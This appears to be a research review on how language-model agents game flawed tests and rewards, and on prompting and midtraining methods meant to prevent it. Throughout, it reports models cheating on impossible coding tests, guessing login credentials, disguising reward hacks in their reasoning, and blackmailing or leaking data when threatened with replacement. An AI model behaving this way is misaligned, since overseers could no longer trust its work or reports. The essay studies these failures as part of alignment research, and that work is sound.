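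Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a clear case of faulty checks. In a small fraction of its training tasks, the model had to operate a computer that showed a login screen, but the prompt gave no suitable credentials. Training favoured runs in which the model guessed common credentials. Anthropic then tested its models in environments that had not shown this fault, and every Claude model tried to guess credentials in every run. An audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either encouraged cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed those environments until it could improve them.

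The behaviour in training was specification gaming. Its spread to new environments resembles goal misgeneralization but doesn't meet the definition, because the training signal was wrong. The test also can't show how much the faulty tasks contributed, because all the models scored 100% and an agent facing a locked screen has little else to try.

The evidence about coding is harder to classify. In a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Anthropic counted only attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, which leaves out code written to fit a poor test. The low rate of rewarded cheating therefore doesn't rule out reward as a cause of the other attempts.

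*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, using eight settings in which cheating would score well. The trained model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average, cheating rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to be able to cheat. The researchers had no access to the training tasks of the leading models they tested, and they could not tell how much of the cheating came from cheats that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

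Changing the wording of an instruction can show whether an instruction can override the habit, but not which kind of training produced it.

### The same task under different wordings

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated heavily on a task to optimise a training program. METR also tried prompts that might reduce cheating, and *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found they could help only in narrow settings.

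A one-week project published by BlueDot repeated METR's task with o3, and the model cheated in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions to say that it must train a model and could not copy the reference one did not help. Adding a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced cheating to three runs in ten. The exact figures mean little with so few runs and a language model as the only judge, but the contrast between clarifying the goal and stating a penalty is interesting.

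*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates an explicit conflict between specification and tests. It takes coding tasks from two collections, one of self-contained problems and one of repairs to real software projects, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the specification. In one version, a single test requires a wrong result; in the other, two tests require different results for the same input. Code can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures how often a model pursues the correlate (passing the tests) instead of the stated goal.

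They compared four wordings on the self-contained problems with contradictory tests. All four told the model to follow the specification and not to modify the tests:

- The loosest also told it to pass all the tests.
- The second left out the request to pass.
- The third asked the model to point out flawed tests and added that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them.
- The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the problem, and not write code to get past the test.

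GPT-5 and o3 cheated in over 85% of tasks under both the first and the second wording. Leaving out the request to pass the tests therefore made little difference, and the models still tried to pass them when the instruction mentioned only the specification. However, the models received a report of failed tests after each submission and could submit up to ten times, which also suggested that passing mattered.

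| Model and tasks | Looser wording | Strictest wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, self-contained problems | over 85% | 1% |
| o3, self-contained problems | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software projects | 55% | 50% |

The choice of wording made no significant difference to success on the unaltered problems, so the strict wording did not reduce cheating by making the models less capable. It nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the self-contained problems, but on the software projects GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time under an adapted version of the strict wording.

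The agents may have disobeyed partly because they had no real way to comply. The strict wording told them to stop, but the program kept running for a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failures. When Zhong and colleagues gave the agents a phrase that ended the run and called for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the software projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the software projects when agents had a fuller set of tools. They suspect this is because developers mostly train the models with such tools, in which case the instruction would have to override a stronger habit.

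### One sentence about priority

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to implement the function according to the specification without modifying the test file, and that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed. In half the runs, they included a note warning that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

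In a later condition, the researchers kept the line about acceptance but put the specification first. They told the agent to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and said that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome.

| Model | Ordinary wording | With auditor's note | With stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
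| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Stating the priority eliminated cheating in all 280 runs, and the agents reported the conflict in 279 of them. Telling the agents in the prompt that they had repeatedly failed and been criticised had raised cheating from 68% to 86% among GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and Qwen under the original wording, but it made no difference under this one.

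The agents understood the task under the ordinary wording. In 97% of the runs in which they cheated, two AI judges found that the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict between the tests and the specification. The ordinary instruction made two demands that the agent could not both meet, and left open which took priority. By default, the two Claude models favoured the specification and the other five models mostly favoured the tests. Reinforcement learning may have produced these defaults, but the experiment did not compare models before and after training. A sentence that addressed the conflict directly outweighed the defaults.

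Ozer and Nti reworded the instructions to rank the two demands, tell the agent what to do with the contradictory test, and make an honest failure acceptable. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered, but the effect of ending the run in ImpossibleBench suggests that giving the agent an acceptable way to fail may be important. The tasks were also small, and the contradictions were easy to find.

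### When the shortcut is optional

On an impossible task, an agent has to cheat or fail. Prasad and colleagues instead gave agents tables of data and asked them to raise a prediction program's score on a public test set. The researchers planted a shortcut in each task that raised this score but was useless on a hidden test set. In two of the three tasks, the data also contained a real pattern that agents could use instead of the shortcut. The third contained only noise, so the honest result was to report that nothing predicted the labels.

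Half of the runs included a validity rule that warned against the kinds of shortcut the researchers had planted. The table shows how often two AI judges classified the final program as cheating.

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
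| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Average | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Prasad and colleagues found a clear effect mainly for GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.5's low cheating rates are misleading because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, and it cheated in 46.8% of the others. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not reduce cheating either, as they cheated in 56.3% of runs with this request and 55.6% without it.

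The rule's small effect contrasts sharply with Ozer and Nti's result, even though both experiments included DeepSeek V4 Pro. One difference is that the agents were still told to raise the public score. The rule restricted how they could do so but did not tell them to accept a lower score, whereas Ozer and Nti told their agents to leave a test failing. It is also harder to tell a planted shortcut from legitimate modelling than to notice that a test contradicts its specification. But failure to notice explains little of the cheating, since six of the seven agents each showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of its runs that both judges classified as cheating.

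Even an instruction that names the exact shortcut may not stop a model from taking it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested such instructions in all eight of their settings. Cheating fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had cheated little to begin with. It fell almost to zero in a simulated sales job but only slightly in the coding settings. Reinforcement learning had also increased cheating most in coding, so a habit from training may explain why the instructions worked less well there. The researchers point out that such instructions would be less effective in practice because real designers would not know every possible exploit in advance. Similarly, a designer who tries to remove correlates from a robot's training data would not know all of them in advance.

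Outside coding, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three puzzles. Each came with files that contained the solution and a program with an exploitable bug. The researchers gave only the rules, added an instruction to follow them, or explicitly forbade hacking. All five models cheated less at each step, but the rate did not reach zero even when the instructions forbade hacking. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less when told this.

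### Whether newer models obey more often

Anthropic has tested some of its models with and without a request not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates on impossible tasks.

| Model and tasks | No request | Request not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
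| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The request reduced Opus 4.6's cheating on the coding tasks by about a sixth and Mythos Preview's by nearly half. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more after the request, while Mythos Preview cheated much less. Mythos Preview, the newer model, also cheated less without the request. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than the company's earlier models in a broad set of simulated scenarios. This measure covers many kinds of constraint, so it is only indirect evidence about cheating.

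OpenAI's models show a similar change in *ImpossibleBench*. Under the strictest wording, o3 cheated on 33% of the self-contained problems and GPT-5 on 1%. All seven models that Ozer and Nti tested in autumn 2026 obeyed the sentence about priority every time. Newer models seem to obey more often when the wording addresses a clear conflict. It is less certain that they obey a general warning while pursuing a score, since most of Prasad and colleagues' agents, all fairly recent, barely responded to one. Default behaviour has not improved everywhere either. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in almost every run under the ordinary wording, although its tasks were simple.

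### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

All of these experiments change the prompt after training. Developers can also change the prompts used during training, and one such change has the opposite effect from what one might expect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, train models on data that contain an unwanted behaviour, using prompts that explicitly request it. For example, a model trained with ordinary prompts on solutions that work only on the provided tests would learn to write such code whenever someone asked for a program. Wichers and colleagues keep the same solutions but change the prompts to request code that works on the provided test cases and fails on other inputs. When the model later receives ordinary prompts, it shows the behaviour less often and largely keeps the useful abilities it learned from the data.

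One explanation is that when the request asks for code that only passes the tests, it accounts for the model's behaviour, so training on that code teaches the model only to follow instructions, which it already does. If the request were an ordinary one, training on the same code would teach the model to write such code in general.

In a simplified case, a model chooses between honest code and code written only to pass the tests, and it writes the second kind with probability p. Each training example of the second kind strengthens the model's preference for such code by an amount proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.99 if p is 1% under an ordinary prompt, but only 0.2 if an explicit request for such code has already raised p to 80%. With the request, the model therefore learns less from each example, and less of what it learns is likely to carry over to other prompts.

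On this account, a prompt that elicits the behaviour more strongly before training should also protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern and suggest choosing prompts by how strongly they elicit the behaviour. The account also implies that the method depends on the model following instructions. Si and colleagues tested a base model that did not respond to an instruction to use a different rule. Such a model would probably gain little protection from a prompt that did not change its behaviour.

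Inoculation, like moving the coin in CoinRun, requires the designer to be able to describe the unwanted behaviour. But inoculation does not require finding every example of it. A designer who knows that some solutions fit only the tests can ask for such code in every prompt without first identifying which solutions those are.

### Behaviour that returns with the prompt

Inoculation may also work partly by tying the behaviour to the training prompt, so that the behaviour disappears when the prompt is removed but could come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and a dataset of insecure code. Training on such code can make a model behave badly on questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Every training example included the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the researchers trained eight copies of the model from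 different random seeds.

The inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under several system prompts, including a benign one. Their bad behaviour under the original prompt is weak evidence of a hidden problem, since that prompt openly asks for it. The misaligned answers under the benign prompt are more worrying, because nothing in that prompt asks for or excuses them.

*Conditional misalignment* thus shows another form of ambiguity. If every bad example comes with the same system prompt, the data don't determine whether the behaviour should be triggered by the prompt's exact wording, its meaning, or some feature it shares with a harmless prompt. A designer who tests the model only without a system prompt would miss the behaviour in all three cases.

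*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger for the behaviour, which a close paraphrase may also set off. After inoculating three open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the researchers restore the prompt and train each model to give the same answers that it gives without any system prompt. This step teaches the models to disregard one particular instruction. To check that the behaviour hasn't moved to other triggers, the researchers also test paraphrases of the prompt, general system prompts and indirect requests to adopt a persona.

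### Stating the goal while rewarding a correlate

Inoculation makes the training prompt consistent with the unwanted behaviour. A designer who writes "follow the specification and do not cheat" in every training prompt instead forbids that behaviour. This is fairly harmless if the checks are correct. As with "get the coin", the model gains no new reason to use an instruction that never changes, but the reward doesn't discourage following it either. If some checks are faulty, the model earns reward for doing what the prompt forbids.

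For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four models by reinforcement on coding tasks with three known ways to cheat. The system prompt described all three in one of five wordings, ranging from a request to use them to a prohibition. Prohibitions delayed cheating and made it less common, but did not prevent it. Cheating also emerged when the system prompt did not mention these methods and the models had learned about them from training documents instead.

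The delay is what one would expect from how reinforcement learning works. In the simplified model with two choices, the average push towards cheating is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (r_cheat − r_honest)

where p is now the probability of cheating and the r terms are the average rewards for cheating and for honest work. Suppose cheating earns 1 and honest work earns 0. If a prohibition lowers p from 20% to 1%, the push falls from 0.16 to about 0.01, because the model seldom tries cheating and so seldom earns the reward for it. But the push still favours cheating, and it grows as cheating becomes more common. A prohibition strong enough to keep the model from ever cheating in training would leave nothing to reinforce. If honest work earns as much as cheating, the last term is zero and there is no push.

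Training can also affect how the model treats the prohibition, because each rewarded cheat makes cheating more likely in response to a prompt that forbids it. The model might learn to ignore the prohibition, interpret it too narrowly, or comply only in what it writes about its actions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports signs of the last. When the prompt prohibited cheating, the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised it. In one case, a model still identified the methods as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

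An instruction that is useful after training can therefore be risky during it. Ozer and Nti's agents obeyed a clear priority when their weights were fixed. If Ozer and Nti had trained the agents with that instruction and rewarded only runs that passed every test, every rewarded run would have been one in which the agent disobeyed. If the mechanism behind inoculation also works in reverse, such training could weaken obedience to similar instructions elsewhere. Testing this would require training matched models with faulty checks under neutral, permissive and prohibiting prompts, then giving all of them new instructions that conflict with the reward. Until someone runs that test, a designer who can't be sure of the checks has reason to be careful about stating the intended goal in the training prompt, because the model could learn to ignore such statements.

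## Stating the intended goal in the training material

Designers can also state the goal in sentences the agent learns from during training, rather than in a command it receives when it acts. These sentences are meant to influence which goal the agent learns when the behaviour it is trained on fits several goals. The examples or rewards remain as ambiguous as before.

### Learning to predict an explanation

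In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this with agents rewarded for picking the odd one out of four objects in a small simulated room. In training, three objects shared a colour, a shape and a texture, and the fourth differed in all three, so the reward did not show which property mattered. In the test, one object had an unusual colour, another an unusual shape and a third an unusual texture, while the fourth had nothing unusual. The agent's choice therefore showed which property it was following.

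Some agents trained on reward alone, while others also learned to produce explanations that mentioned only one of the three properties. The explanations described the object next to the agent and, after the agent chose, gave the reason the choice was right or wrong, for instance that the object was the only striped one. The table shows how often the agents chose an object based on each property.

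| Property | Agents without explanations | Agents that learned explanations naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The explanations worked through an auxiliary loss, an extra quantity that training reduces alongside the usual one. The agent's network condenses what it has seen into a list of numbers, m. One part of the network uses m to choose actions, and another uses it to write the explanation word by word. Leaving out a term for reconstructing the image, training minimises

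L = L_reward + λ × L_explanation, where L_explanation = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, m)

Here wₜ is the t-th word of the explanation, and λ (about 0.03) sets the explanation's weight in the loss. The loss is high if m lacks the information needed to predict the words. To explain that an object is right because of its texture, the network has to represent textures and compare them, and the part that chooses actions can then use the same representations. The loss doesn't force it to, so an agent could predict every explanation perfectly and still choose by colour, but few choices were based on colour.

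The agents needed no explanations at test time. Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving agents the explanations as input, but this did not help them learn the odd-one-out task. When the explanations were both input and prediction target, agents did worse than with prediction alone. An agent is penalized for failing to predict a target but not for ignoring an input. If the input already contains the target, the agent can copy it without examining the objects. This comparison measured how well agents learned the task, not which property they preferred after ambiguous training, but it fits what happened when Kim and colleagues gave CoinRun policies a constant sentence.

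The researchers also had some agents follow instructions, such as to pick the red object, in half of the episodes. This taught the agents the properties' names, but they learned the odd-one-out task no better than agents without this practice. Explanations drawn at random from all possible ones didn't help either, so the extra prediction work alone can't explain the benefit of the original explanations.

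The agents started without any English, so "red" was only a label to them, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that predictions in some other form could probably serve the same purpose. The agents could learn the labels because colours, shapes and textures recombined from one episode to the next. If every triangle had been red, an explanation that mentioned triangles would have been as ambiguous as the reward. The method therefore still needs varied data, but to teach the words rather than to make the reward unambiguous. One clear advantage over moving the coin in CoinRun is that the designer only has to name the intended property, without thinking of its correlates.

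### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

A language model already knows natural language, so designers can write about the goal at length in its training material. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, do this during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model spec is a developer's document setting out how its model should behave and, often, why. The researchers use a language model to generate many documents that discuss the spec, train the target model on them, and then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour.

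Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they favour American things, or for no further reason. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specs, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability spec preferred more affordable art, transport and clothes, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

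Documents that praise affordability might make a model favour cheap things even if it was never trained on the cheese preferences. Li and colleagues therefore tested models trained on the documents and general instructions but not on the preferences. These models showed the intended values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the preferences.

That control doesn't fully separate the two influences, because the cheese data might add something of their own. If the documents change what the model learns from the cheese data, the effect of both together should exceed the sum of their separate effects. With T for how strongly the model shows the value, the excess is

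T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose 40% of a model's choices favour affordable things without either kind of training, 60% after the documents alone, 45% after the cheese data alone, and 65% after both. The excess is then 65 − 45 − 60 + 40 = 0. The documents raised the percentage by 20 points with or without the cheese data, so they didn't change what the model learned from that data.

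Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated this excess for six models and both specs. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama showed an excess of 0.16 for the pro-American spec and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo showed 0.20 for affordability and none for the pro-American spec. Three of the models trained on the pro-American documents expressed stronger pro-American views without the cheese data than with it. The reproduction was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and it used one training run per model, while Li and colleagues used four. Still, the cheese result looks less dependable than the original experiment suggested.

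### From conversations to an agent's decisions

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model manages a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in which the assistant behaved well. They are equally consistent with a model that would also behave well as an agent under threat and one that behaves well only in conversation.

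The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions. The middle column is for models fine-tuned on good answers with written reasoning, without the documents.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
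| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents helped Qwen2.5 far more than Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they measured 3% for Qwen2.5 with the documents and 48% without, but 11% and 14% for Qwen3. More fine-tuning can also replace the documents to some extent. When Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 eventually came close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents. With fewer examples, the documents greatly reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed, and Qwen2.5 took about 40 times as many examples to do as well without them.

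The content of the spec also mattered. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions of similar length, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 sometimes reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. The share of such cases fell from 20% to 12% with subrules and to 2% with explanations. A rule in words can fit more than one policy, as "extract minerals" did for the deep-sea submersible, and giving the reason for the rule helps to exclude some of them.

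### A charter that agrees with profit

Baines and colleagues wanted to control exactly how ambiguous the behaviour was, so they invented a sea-trading world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages. A dispatcher might maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew, or it might follow a charter whose rules don't involve cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties.

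In one of the fine-tuning examples, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has skill 5 and quotes a total of 405 coins. The other four crews have skill 2 or 3, and the cheapest would cost 510. Kest is the only qualified crew and also the cheapest, and the assistant assigns Kest without giving a reason. All 8,192 examples in the basic experiment were ambiguous in this way.

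Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents from the invented world. One copy was trained on documents such as manuals, audits and memos about dispatchers who follow the charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. The charter and profit sets each contained about 47.5 million tokens and were repeated four times. The tests used voyages where following the charter and maximising profit required different crews.

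In further runs, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones where the two goals conflicted and the assistant followed one of them. Each cell below gives the share of test decisions that followed the charter, then the share that maximised profit.

| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
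| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

With ambiguous examples, the documents almost completely determined the goal. This is the clearest evidence that language in the training material can resolve an ambiguity in the behaviour. But 164 examples that favoured profit reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above the control. Increasing the charter documents to a billion tokens hardly helped; the rate still fell from 89% to 17%.

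The opposite case was less extreme. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents followed profit in 46% of decisions, down from 92%. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal too, but the model still chose profit slightly more often than the charter. (Where a row doesn't add up to 100%, the model picked another crew or gave an unreadable answer. Unreadable answers made up 38% of the decisions in the cell with 0% and 62%.)

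The 2% of examples could outweigh so many documents because the other 98% are equally likely under both goals and so provide no evidence about which one is right. All of the evidence in the examples comes from the 164, and they all favour profit. Even if a profit-seeking dispatcher were only 1.1 times as likely as a charter-following one to make each of those choices, 164 of them would multiply the odds in favour of profit by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about 6 million. Langosco and colleagues found something similar without language, when moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

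So a model that switches to profit has in one sense generalized correctly from its examples. But the 164 examples might be mistakes. Real fine-tuning data contain errors, and documents stating the goal were meant to make a model robust to them.

Baines and colleagues also tried a balanced mixture, in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. This too removed most of the documents' effect. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, and the model could match these best by following each goal half the time, whatever the documents described.

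The documents gave more protection in the agentic misalignment tests. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good answers in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning data with answers that violated the spec. When 2% of the answers were bad, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 31% of tests if it had trained on the documents and in 65% if it had not. But even with the documents, its rate rose from 6% with no bad answers to 67% when a fifth were bad, which was the rate it had started with. Qwen3 deteriorated more slowly.

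### Knowing the charter without following it

The model that had switched to profit could still describe the charter. Baines and colleagues compared it with the model trained on purely ambiguous examples. They quizzed both on the charter's rules, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed everyday questions that set a rule against a profit. The two models gave nearly the same answers, so a tester who only talked to them would not have learned that the first followed the charter in 13% of its decisions and the second in 90%.

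The two models also responded differently to price. The charter's crew normally cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. As the researchers raised that premium, the model trained on ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew, while the other model chose it less and less often.

For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, listing the charter's rules in the prompt made a significant difference, but reminding it of its role during the test or telling it to follow the charter by name did not.

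Some of the documents' influence may have come from examples rather than from statements of the goal. About half of the charter documents worked through a particular case, such as a memo explaining why one crew should have received a voyage instead of another. The generators could invent cases where the charter and the cheapest quote disagreed, and such a case is close to a demonstration in prose. With Gemma 3 12B, the ordinary documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that described the practice without any worked cases raised it only to 37%.

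### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Designers can't demonstrate everything they want from a model, so midtraining is appealing largely because the documents can state rules that the examples don't show. Baines and colleagues tested this with two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers. All of the fine-tuning examples now followed the charter, even where it was expensive, but neither of these rules ever affected the choice, so a model could score perfectly by learning only the other five.

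Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the two undemonstrated rules, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two rules with general descriptions, so the gains again depended partly on examples.

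In another experiment, the documents described a fictional "Python 4" with eight odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing "AND" in capitals. The fine-tuning examples used only four of them. The table shows how often models applied the other four as fine-tuning went on.

| Model | No examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
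| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Here fine-tuning weakened what the models had learned from the documents about the undemonstrated rules, even though no example openly broke them. This is possibly because the models learned to write code like the examples, which didn't use these features. Reinforcement learning on a version of Gemma 4 that reasons before answering went better. The model's use of the undemonstrated rules rose during training but levelled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

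### Reward in place of examples

Developers of leading models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so Baines and colleagues repeated the dispatch experiment with rewards for correct assignments. They used Gemma 4 26B, adding the weight changes from midtraining to the publicly released chat model. All the tasks were ambiguous, so following the charter earned the same reward as pursuing profit.

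After ordinary fine-tuning, the charter documents still made a clear difference. The paper's main text gives this difference as 34%, but its full results imply 20 percentage points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and models with and without the documents mostly chose profit. When the model could reason first, the documents helped moderately before reinforcement learning and slightly less after it. The model often narrowed down the candidates using ideas from the charter, sometimes quoted word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

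One goal may have been easier to pursue than the other. Finding the cheapest crew takes some arithmetic, while following the charter requires applying several tests in the right order. If the model made fewer mistakes comparing prices than applying the charter, choosing the cheapest crew would have earned it more reward, although a perfect dispatcher would earn the same either way. Baines and colleagues did not test this.

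OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, examined a longer course of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). These were mock news features, film plots, lectures and other texts about AIs that face a temptation and behave well. They trained a second copy on similar documents in which the AIs behave badly, and a control copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

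On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the model trained on documents about good AIs ranked first and the one trained on documents about bad AIs ranked last, as expected. The differences were smaller than those in *Alignment Pretraining*. In conversation, the two models had similar results on five of seven tests, and both did at least as well as the control. In tests of agents, including impossible coding tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

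If models simply imitate the AIs they read about, a model trained on stories of bad AIs should not behave better than one that read no such stories. OpenAI suggests that stories of either good or bad AIs may make good and bad behaviour more salient to the model, which could then learn good behaviour more easily from later training. The language in the stories would then affect training without determining which goal the model learns.

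### Reasons attached to good behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions in 22% of tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

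They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction telling the assistant to think about ethics, openness or respect for rules, and removed that instruction before training. The assistant still resisted every time, but now it tended to discuss its values while resisting. Training on the transcripts made with the best of these instructions lowered the rate to about 3%. The actions were the same in both sets of transcripts, so what the model learned depended on the reasons given for them. This resembles the experiment of Lampinen and colleagues, in which agents also learned to produce a reason for the right choice. A language model has the further advantage that it can write out its reasons before acting and then act on them.

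In a quite different set of examples, the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens of this advice matched the best result from the temptation scenarios with a tenth of the data or less, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

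Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of admirable AIs. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and some described only difficult conversations with users. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Documents about "Claude" can help only if the model connects that name with its own behaviour. Models trained on these documents still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Before any of this training, Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model could therefore learn what Claude values without applying those values to the agent it is acting as.

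In a research update of June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind adapted the method of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash, and modelled its data generation partly on that of Kutasov and colleagues. The team generated documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits, and conversations in which Gemini showed those traits. They then tested whether the model would, among other things, encourage a user's delusions, break rules to reach a target or give way to an auditor's pressure over several turns. Training on the conversations improved the results in all four kinds of test. Training on the documents improved most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations.

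The team worked on the documents for many weeks without a positive result, and the early models often lost other abilities. Some could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained seemed to help, as did deciding which trait each document should show, how, and why. The team did not test these changes separately.

They also found that training material can introduce correlates of its own. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was reasonable, but the dataset contained too many of them, and the model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when the user asked what 1 + 1 was. It had learned to always ask, a rule that fitted the examples as well as the intended one did.

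### Why the studies disagree

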